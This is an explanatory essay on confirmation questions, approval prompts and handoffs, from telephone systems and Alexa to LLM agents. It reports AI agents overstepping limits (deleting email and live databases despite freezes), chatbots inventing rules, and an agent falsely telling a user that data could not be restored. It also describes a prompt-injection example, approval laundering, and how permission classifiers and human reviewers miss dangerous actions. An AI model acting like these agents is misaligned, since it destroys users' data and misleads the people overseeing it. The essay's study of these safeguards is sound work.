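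HIGGINS users failed to correct 82% of the system's wrong implicit checks. Skantze suggests that users often didn't recognise short phrases such as "a red building" as checks, partly because of how the system pronounced them. The ranges are therefore specific to this system, and Skantze had not yet tested them in live dialogues. But they suggest where AT&T's system went wrong. It asked the caller to repeat a phone number but accepted its own interpretation of the whole task, even though misunderstanding the task is usually the more serious mistake.

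Counting syllables is a poor way to measure some losses. A pedestrian who goes to the wrong cash machine can turn round, but a caller may be unable to reverse a payment or take back a message. Designers of systems that take such actions have to estimate those losses another way.

### Home assistants and background speech

People who call a telephone system are usually talking to it, but a smart speaker in a kitchen has to detect whether anyone is addressing it. Amazon's Echo listens for "Alexa", the name of its voice assistant, and treats what follows as a request. Incidents in 2017 and 2018 tested whether confirmation could protect people from the Echo's mistakes.

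CNN (2017) reported that a six-year-old girl in Dallas talked to her family's Echo about a dollhouse and cookies. A dollhouse costing about $170 and a tin of sugar cookies then arrived at the house. In a local television interview quoted by Digital Trends, the girl said the device had asked whether she wanted the item and she had said yes.

If that is right, the confirmation worked as Amazon had designed it, because the girl did want a dollhouse. But she had no authority to buy one, and confirming that someone wants an item doesn't establish whether they are allowed to order it.

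The details are disputed. Amazon told Adweek that an accidental purchase was unlikely, since the girl would have had to place two orders and confirm each one. Snopes, a fact-checking site, tried to trigger an order with the girl's reported words and couldn't.

A San Diego television presenter, Jim Patton, then repeated the story on air with the words "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) reports that "a handful" of viewers said their own devices had tried to order one, and that Patton did not think any purchase had gone through. Snopes found no confirmed orders either, so there is little evidence for later accounts of a wave of unwanted dollhouses.

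Amazon said that every voice purchase needed a "yes", and Snopes found the same when it placed test orders. The broadcast may have woken some devices and started an order, but it was unlikely to include a "yes" just when a device asked for confirmation. Confirmation probably prevented those purchases, even though voice purchasing was on by default and the devices did not distinguish between speakers.

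The more serious failure came in 2018, when a woman in Portland, Oregon, identified in the press only as Danielle, learned that her Echo had recorded a conversation in her home and sent it to one of her husband's employees in Seattle. The employee proved it by telling the couple they had been talking about hardwood floors. *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* (Pullen, 2018) prints Amazon's explanation, which the Seattle television station KIRO 7 also received.

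According to Amazon, a word in the background conversation sounded like "Alexa" and woke the device, which then interpreted more of the conversation as a request to send a message. It asked "To whom?" and matched the talk that followed to a name in the contact list. It then asked for confirmation by saying the name and "right?", and interpreted the background talk as "right". On this account, the device registered a "yes" to an explicit question that nobody had answered.

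But Danielle told KIRO 7 that the device had not audibly warned her before sending the recording. The questions may have been too quiet to notice, or Amazon's account may be incomplete. Either way, the couple had no real chance to object. Amazon called the incident extremely rare, but WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* mentions a man in North Carolina who said his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent the year before.

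Amazon also described the sequence of events as unlikely, but the four mistakes had a common cause. The device was treating a conversation between two people as speech addressed to it, and as long as that continued, each new question gave it another chance to find an answer in the conversation. If the mistakes had been independent, and each had a chance of one in 100, all four would occur together once in 100 million times. The last question was especially weak, since "right" is a common word in conversation.

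The rule's m was much higher here than the 6% in the Dutch study. With p = 0.95, c = 1 and L = 200, asking is no longer worthwhile once m exceeds 0.9, because the question still incurs c but the answer provides almost no information. A low m measured with attentive callers is weak evidence of what m will be for a device that nobody is listening to.

A check adds little protection if it can fail for the same reason as the thing it checks. On the telephone, an explicit confirmation usually adds new information because the caller knows what they want. The recogniser may still mishear the answer, so the check is only partly independent. In Danielle's home, the device treated the same background conversation as both the request and the approval, and a second spoken question would have had the same weakness.

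Paek and Horvitz had anticipated this problem. Their system estimated separately whether it had recognised some words and whether the user was paying attention to it, so it had a category for speech that it could understand but that was meant for somebody else. The evidence for attention came partly from a desktop camera and software that estimated how likely the user was to be looking directly at the camera. This evidence can also be wrong, but a conversation about hardwood floors doesn't make that error more likely.

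The Dallas family took a simpler precaution and turned on Amazon's existing option to require a four-digit code for purchases on their Echo. Background talk is very unlikely to contain the right four digits at the right moment, and a child who doesn't know the code can't approve an order. The code works only while it stays secret, which is difficult when the parents have to say it aloud in the kitchen.

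## When an LLM agent exceeds its authority

The older systems asked confirmation questions to catch wrong interpretations. An LLM agent can interpret a request correctly and still overreach, which means it does, decides or promises something the user has not authorized.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email account. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent started deleting messages and kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. When she asked about her instruction, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it.

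The agent apparently understood the task but made a decision that Yue had kept for herself. It would have been a misunderstanding if the agent had taken "suggest" to mean "delete". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that the outcome doesn't affect whether an agent has overreached. Under the same instruction, an agent that deletes only advertisements still oversteps, even though the user loses nothing of value. They also distinguish authority from ability, since being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to do so.

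An agent overreaches in words when it makes an unauthorised promise or invents a rule, which it can do without using any tool. Overreach in action usually has a side effect, a change outside the conversation such as a payment or a deleted file. An agent also overreaches in action when it reads private records that the task doesn't require.

Some cases involve both what an agent says and what it does. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to find the cause of a programming error and let it consult an online forum. The agent posted a reply there from the user's account that included sensitive code. The harm came from the content of the reply, but the agent needed a tool call to post it, and software could have blocked that call.

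### Invented rules and promises

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

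Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

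Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its tariff but did not produce them. Rivers ordered it to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages.

This case is on the border between a factual error and overreach. The chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy, a factual error like giving an old phone number. But the misstatement led Moffatt to expect money that the airline had not agreed to pay, which had the same effect as an unauthorised promise. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information.

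The case is weak evidence about LLM agents because, as the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution*, the decision does not establish what kind of chatbot Air Canada used. An employee could have written the false sentence in advance. The ruling is still relevant to owners of LLM agents, because Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

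In a clearer case from April 2025, users of the software company Cursor's code editor found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. One wrote to customer support and received a reply signed "Sam" that, as quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a chatbot, and Cursor had no such rule. After some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, the company's cofounder, Michael Truell, corrected the reply on Reddit. He also apologised and blamed a bug for the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

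Sam, the chatbot, understood the question, but it announced a restriction on what customers had paid for, which only the company had the authority to impose. If Sam had only guessed wrong about the cause of the logouts, that would have been an ordinary factual error.

### Deletions without permission

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his approval. By SaaStr's count, he repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

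Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted violating an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. It said it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself.

Lemkin had not realised that the application used a single database for both testing and live data. Within days, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate the two, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes that the agent makes to the structure of the test database can still carry over when the user publishes a new version. Replit warns the user if these changes could remove data and applies them only after the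 user approves. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

A similar deletion followed in April 2026, when Cursor's coding agent, running a Claude model, erased the live database of the company PocketOS and the backups stored beside it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the agent did this without asking anyone to confirm. The deletion took nine seconds and the agent later apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

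An incident from July 2026 is harder to classify. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after confusing it with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. If the developer had allowed the agent to wipe the test database, the agent chose a permitted action but applied it to the wrong target. That is closer to mistaking Boston for Austin than to ignoring a freeze, though the developer still had not allowed the result. Reminding the agent of its limits would probably have achieved little, because it had mistaken the live database for the test one. Denying it access to the live database would have prevented the loss, as it would have in Lemkin's case.

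### How often agents overreach

These incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their authority, but not how often. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents do this by giving them tasks they could complete without breaking a limit, while leaving a forbidden action available.

Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, shopping and healthcare. For each task, they wrote down what the user asked for, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed the user's permission. They ran four models in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), and the agent could consult a simulated user. Another model checked each run for the forbidden actions. It agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 runs.

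Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on tasks such as tidying a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. *SNARE* (2026) builds on their work with a method for generating scenarios that provoke agents into exceeding their authority. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Cao, Zeng and colleagues gave 13 models tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email that the agent could have written without doing so.

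| Study | Tasks | Runs | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Everyday and professional | 6,864 | 19.2% overall, 10.5% to 26.6% by set-up |
| Qu and colleagues | Coding | About 7,500 | 0.2% to 27.7% by set-up |
| *SNARE* | Coding | 10,000 | 19.5% overall |
| Cao and colleagues | Seven areas, including finance and security | 25,207 | 2.9% to 60.5% by model |

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its permission in one of them. That is true only of tasks like theirs, which they built from situations where agents had already overreached. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if the agent took a forbidden step in at least two of eight trial runs, and they describe the resulting set of tasks as a stress test. One of the two models they used for those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest rate of overreach, perhaps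 partly because the selection favored tasks on which it overstepped. The close agreement between 19.2% and 19.5% is therefore probably a coincidence.

The rates also depend on what counts as a violation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) finds that coding agents created unrequested files in up to 79% of runs on one type of task. Many were test scripts, which are a nuisance but rarely dangerous.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that completed more tasks did not overreach less. Cao and colleagues found that more capable models overreached more, but the weakest models they tested often got too little done to break a limit. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate of overreach, 2.9%, and completed only 27% of its tasks. Among the models that completed over 90% of their tasks, the rate ranged from 43% to 61%.

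The forbidden step was rarely necessary. On 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run succeeded without it.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to search the records of 20,574 real coding sessions for points where a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 10.2% of these, the agent had gone beyond the request on its own initiative. For example, some agents changed code when the developer had only asked a question about it, and others added features nobody had asked for. That is about one such objection for every 12 or 13 sessions.

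The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.3% of the objections, although some of these instructions were rules about style or working method rather than limits on authority. It had misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%. An objection could have more than one label. These figures leave out overreach that the developer never noticed or undid without objecting.

About 90% of the 16,118 failures did nothing worse than waste the developer's effort and reduce their trust, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for instance by finalising a software release without confirmation. Tang and colleagues warn against taking the rarity of such damage as a sign that the agents are safe, because developers were watching and correcting them. The agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3% of the cases where the records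 showed how it ended.

### Why agents overreach

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents more for working code and finished tasks than for obeying a developer's limits, which is harder to measure. From early 2025 to April 2026, the share of objections about faulty code fell while the share about broken instructions rose. This fits their explanation, but because these are shares of a total, the share about instructions could also have risen if agents had only become better at coding. In Zhang and colleagues' results, 1,209 of the 6,327 runs that completed the task included a forbidden action, and a reward based only on completion would have counted those runs as successes. None of these studies trained a model with and without such a reward, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

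Qu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that broad permissions matter. They ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in four coding products. It overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. They attribute OpenHands' low rate to its practice of asking before it continues. Its agents completed slightly more tasks than those in the other products, so they were not avoiding overreach by doing less. The exact rates are uncertain because a human check of 50 runs found that about a quarter of the violations flagged by the scoring software were false alarms.

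The framework made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where average rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7%. They had deliberately left every forbidden action possible in all three frameworks, including OpenHands. The two results are compatible if most of the gap comes from a product's permission settings rather than the rest of its design. Permissions explain why an agent can do damage, but not why it attempts a forbidden action.

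A third possible cause is that the agent loses an instruction in a long context. Yue's agent had followed the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the rule about waiting apparently disappeared when software compressed the earlier text to make room. The agent's later statement that it remembered the rule doesn't show whether it had lost the rule earlier, since Yue's question had just reminded it.

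Lost instructions probably explain only a minority of cases. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of the failures to lost context and 36.5% to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. These labels are rough, and the researchers could not determine the cause of another 26.9% from the records. Agents also overreached in Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where a five-minute limit left little time to forget instructions. An instruction can also become less effective while it is still in the context. In Anthropic's reruns of the cybersecurity incident, a reminder stopped the model much less often when a few turns separated it from the harmful step.

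Often the user has never stated the limit. Qu and colleagues tested the effect of stating it, using 76 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version spelled out what the agent could touch. Removing that passage raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% in Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much smaller, at 2.6 percentage points, in a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways. Clear limits evidently help, but Lemkin's agent overreached despite very clear warnings.

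An agent can also ask when a limit is unclear. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overreached in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The researchers did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks prompted a question. The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%).

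### Overreach and mishearing

The older telephone systems also did things that callers had not asked for, but usually because they misrecognized speech, and their mistakes stayed within a fixed list of commands. AT&T's system placed a call for somebody who had asked about a bill, but it could not have cancelled the caller's account. By contrast, the owner of an LLM agent with general access to a database or an inbox has to anticipate harmful actions and forbid or block them.

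A fixed list of sentences protects less well against false promises, because the company can write a wrong sentence itself. That is what happened with Air Canada's chatbot if it used prepared text. But such an error is the same for every customer and the company can correct it by editing one sentence, whereas a language model can invent a different rule for each customer.

The older safeguards against error also don't prevent overreach. A rejection threshold would not have stopped Yue's agent if it had interpreted her request correctly and with complete confidence. Likewise, the rule for when to confirm never recommends asking if the interpretation is certain to be right, however large the loss from the agent's next action. Even if the agent had asked "Do you want suggestions for this inbox?" and Yue had truthfully answered "yes", it could still have deleted her messages.

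## Asking a person to approve an LLM agent's actions

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. For example, Summer Yue's agent could have asked, "May I delete these messages?" Such a prompt checks whether the system has understood the request, as the older confirmation questions did, and also whether the user permits the action.

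### How agents decide when to ask

Developers decide which actions an agent can take without approval by using fixed lists of actions, rules that the user sets, and a second model that judges the risk of each action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines all three. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fixed list lets the agent read and search files freely, because these actions change nothing. Users can add rules that always allow particular commands. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits in version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

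Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate language model with more than twenty rules about what to block. The rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and skipping review of changes to shared systems.

The user chooses a mode that determines how often Claude Code asks for approval. In manual mode, it asks before it runs commands or changes files. In bypass mode it hardly ever asks, although Anthropic notes that the user's "deny" rules still apply. In auto mode, the classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced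 that auto mode would be the default for individual and team plans from August, so many users now see few approval prompts.

Google treats a different set of actions as consequential for its browsing agent, Gemini in Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may hand the task back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form, schedules an event or opens a site with sensitive financial or health data. Most of these actions commit the user to something or involve other people, while Claude Code's rules mainly protect data and computer systems. Google also has a second model check each action before it reaches the browser, but warns that the agent may still complete a purchase without permission.

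A customer-service agent, such as the one in Sierra's airline tests, needs the customer's explicit "yes" before it makes a booking, because a booking is consequential. But the customer can't authorise a refund that the airline's policy forbids. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that such an agent serves many people with different goals, so no single customer's wishes can determine its permissions. They cite a report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

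Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval very often or relied on automated review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, while its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the researchers had chosen "Needs approval".

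### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a user who read every request would also approve 97% of them if that many were harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

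The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real project, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The article doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers behaved. People probably overestimate how careful they are, or don't recognise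 dangerous commands.

Many users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* finds that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users do so in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

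*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the action's effect clear.

### What habitual approval does to the rule for when to ask

The confirmation rule was to ask when (1 − p)(1 − m)L > c. For an approval prompt, p is the probability that the user would permit the action if they understood it, and m is the probability that they approve an action they would not have permitted. L is still the loss from a wrong action, and c is still the burden of asking.

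With p = 0.95 and c = 1, asking attentive callers like those in the Dutch study (m = 0.06) is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 21. For Anthropic's testers, the loss has to exceed about 118 early in a session (m = 0.83) and 400 after 50 prompts (m = 0.95). As m approaches 1, the left side of the rule approaches zero, so asking takes time but prevents almost no unacceptable actions. The threshold is higher still for routine commands. If only one action in a thousand is unacceptable and m = 0.95, the loss has to exceed 20,000.

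Repeated prompts probably also raise m, an effect that the rule leaves out. A prompt about a harmless edit may make the user less likely to notice a dangerous deletion an hour later.

A tired person adds little safety to an automatic check. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

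The classifier also has weaknesses. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A careful person would probably do better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

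### Rules that users set in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task.

The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

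The third group blocked 39.6% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for the first group and 53.9% for the second. The difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while the first group approved 40%. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed a little from the start.

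Some of these approvals were not mistakes. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Someone who understands a request and approves it has authorised the action, even if it wasn't part of the original task. Yan's figures therefore overstate m.

The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but people chose "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules. A firm limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention later in the day, but people are reluctant to set one before they have seen the case.

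### What the prompt shows

An approval means little if the prompt misdescribes the action. Agents sometimes report work they haven't done, so an agent's summary is a poor basis for permission. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, not Claude's explanations. When Anthropic also included Claude's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier got worse at detecting overreach.

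Ordinary software can instead build the approval prompt from the tool call, showing the exact command, file or recipient, so the agent can't describe a deletion as "tidying up". The prompt then shows what the software will run, but not always what will happen. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

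The harm may also come from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks the user for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed and the prompt is accurate, but approving it sends the auditor the invoice details the user wanted to keep private.

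Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
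| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, software tracked which files the agent had used to make other files. The approval prompt could then show that the attachment came from the full invoices, next to the user's instruction to send only totals, and leave the judgement to the user.

Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but they took longer to decide. It is uncertain whether the last version was better than the full log, because the study's margin of error includes no difference. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either one. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, a dangerous request may come once in hundreds, and a well-written prompt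 has the same m as a bad one if nobody reads it.

The software also has to carry out exactly the action it showed the user. Hossain and colleagues cite work on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the agent performs another. Their design ties each approval to the exact details the user reviewed and checks again if those details change.

### Approving a plan, or undoing a step

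Some agents, such as the coding agent Devin, ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is not quite fair, because there is much more in a plan to disagree with, including matters of taste. Rejecting a plan also doesn't mean the user spotted a danger.

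A plan can't list every command, because the agent chooses many of them as it works. A user who approves a plan to "remove unused files" hasn't seen which files the agent will consider unused. Plan approval is a good way to agree on the approach, but a deletion during the plan may still need its own check.

Users can also check the work at intervals. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *When Should Users Check?* that people who discover an error trace it back through the agent's steps, correct it, and have the agent redo everything that followed. An early check takes time but leaves less to redo. If each of 30 steps independently has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error by the end is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

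Zhou and colleagues built a model that times the checks to minimise the expected total time. In a study with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. But Zhou and colleagues assume that the agent can redo a faulty step. This holds for a spreadsheet but not for a payment, so checks timed this way may come too late to prevent harm.

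For actions that the user can reverse, undo can replace approval. Undo lowers L rather than m. If backups let the user recover 95% of a loss of 200, the remaining loss is 10, and with p = 0.95 and c = 1 asking is no longer worthwhile, even for attentive users. Claude Code relies on this when it edits project files without asking. The user still has to notice the mistake, and the agent must not be able to delete the backups, which Cursor's agent did at PocketOS. The user also needs a way to undo changes without relying on the agent, since Replit's agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible.

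A delay can help with some irreversible actions. For example, software could hold an email for ten minutes before sending it and let the user cancel. Yue might not have had to run to her computer if each deletion had been delayed. But silence then counts as agreement, as it did with implicit confirmation, and a user who is asleep or in a meeting will not object in time. A delay suits a message that the user is likely to see in time, but a large payment needs an explicit "yes".

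An agent can hand the final step to the user, as Gemini in Chrome does for payments. This is stricter than asking for approval, because a user who has to complete the payment can't approve it with a reflexive click on "allow". It is too slow for routine actions but reasonable for rare and expensive ones.

### Asking what the user means

An agent may need to ask a question before it has any action to propose. In one internal incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Claude could have asked a clarifying question ("Do you mean the branches on your computer or on the server?") before requesting permission for a specific action ("May I delete these branches from the server?").

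The two questions address different uncertainties. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of understanding a request and, if it has understood, a 90% chance that the user permits the action it chooses. The chance that the action is acceptable is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Clarifying the request can raise this to 90% at most, because the user may still object to how the agent carries it out. An approval prompt can catch both kinds of mistake, but only if the user reads it, and only after the agent has done the work leading up to it. The person who can clarify the request may also not be the person who can approve the action, as in the case of the six-year-old's dollhouse.

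LLMs have rarely asked clarifying questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from the LLM services WildChat and Bing Chat. They had GPT-4o mini label the purpose of each turn and checked a sample of its labels against their own. The LLMs asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified something in 6% of theirs.

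Shaikh and colleagues conclude that LLMs are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but they compare LLM assistants with human users, who have a different job in the conversation. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so these figures don't show that an LLM clarifies less than a person in the same role.

Other differences are clearer. Users of the LLM services asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the LLMs did, while users in MultiWOZ asked 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. LLMs also gave users much more than they requested in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. When a request is unclear, an LLM tends to cover several possibilities in one long answer. In a chat this wastes some reading time, but an agent that acts on every possibility can do damage.

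The researchers then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. A model passes if it asks a clarifying or follow-up question when the request calls for one and answers directly otherwise. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They passed on 96% of the requests that needed no question but on only 2% of those that did. Telling a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when to ask raised its score to 54%, which suggests that much of the problem was the models' default behavior rather than their abilities.

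Some of the test's expected answers are debatable, however. One of the requests labelled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", which a model can usefully answer straight away. The researchers decided which requests needed a question by using a program that predicted how users would react, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is guessing). They kept only the requests with its most confident predictions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

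All of these models are now old, and newer agents do ask. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupt it. This measure differs from Shaikh and colleagues', so it can't show how much LLMs have improved. It also doesn't show whether Claude Code asks at the right moments, since an agent can ask many questions about a program's design and still delete a database without asking.

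## Handing a conversation to a person

In a handoff, a person takes over the whole conversation, whereas with an approval prompt, they make one decision and the agent then continues. A company needs handoffs for requests its system can't handle and for decisions only an employee has the authority to make.

The difficulty is deciding when to transfer a caller. If the system does it too early, an employee spends time on a call the system could have finished. If it waits too long, the employee gets an angry caller, or the caller hangs up.

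AT&T tested an early system, How May I Help You, on calls from real customers at a customer care centre. The system could recognise 14 tasks, such as making a person-to-person call or giving credit for a misdialled number. A further category, "other", was for requests that had to go to an operator. Because the system could fail to recognise that a request was out of scope, a human agent also listened to every call and took over on noticing a problem.

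Walker and colleagues studied 4,692 calls from the trial. They classed about 33% as problematic because the caller hung up, the listening agent took over, or the system completed the wrong task, as it did for the caller who asked about a bill. These labels are rough, since a caller may have hung up for an unrelated reason, such as a crying child, and some listening agents were probably quicker to step in than others.

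### Predicting which calls would fail

Having a person listen to every call saves little labour. Walker and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict whether a call would go wrong from its first two exchanges, where an exchange is one turn by the system and one by the caller. A later warning would often have come too late, because 97% of the calls had five exchanges or fewer.

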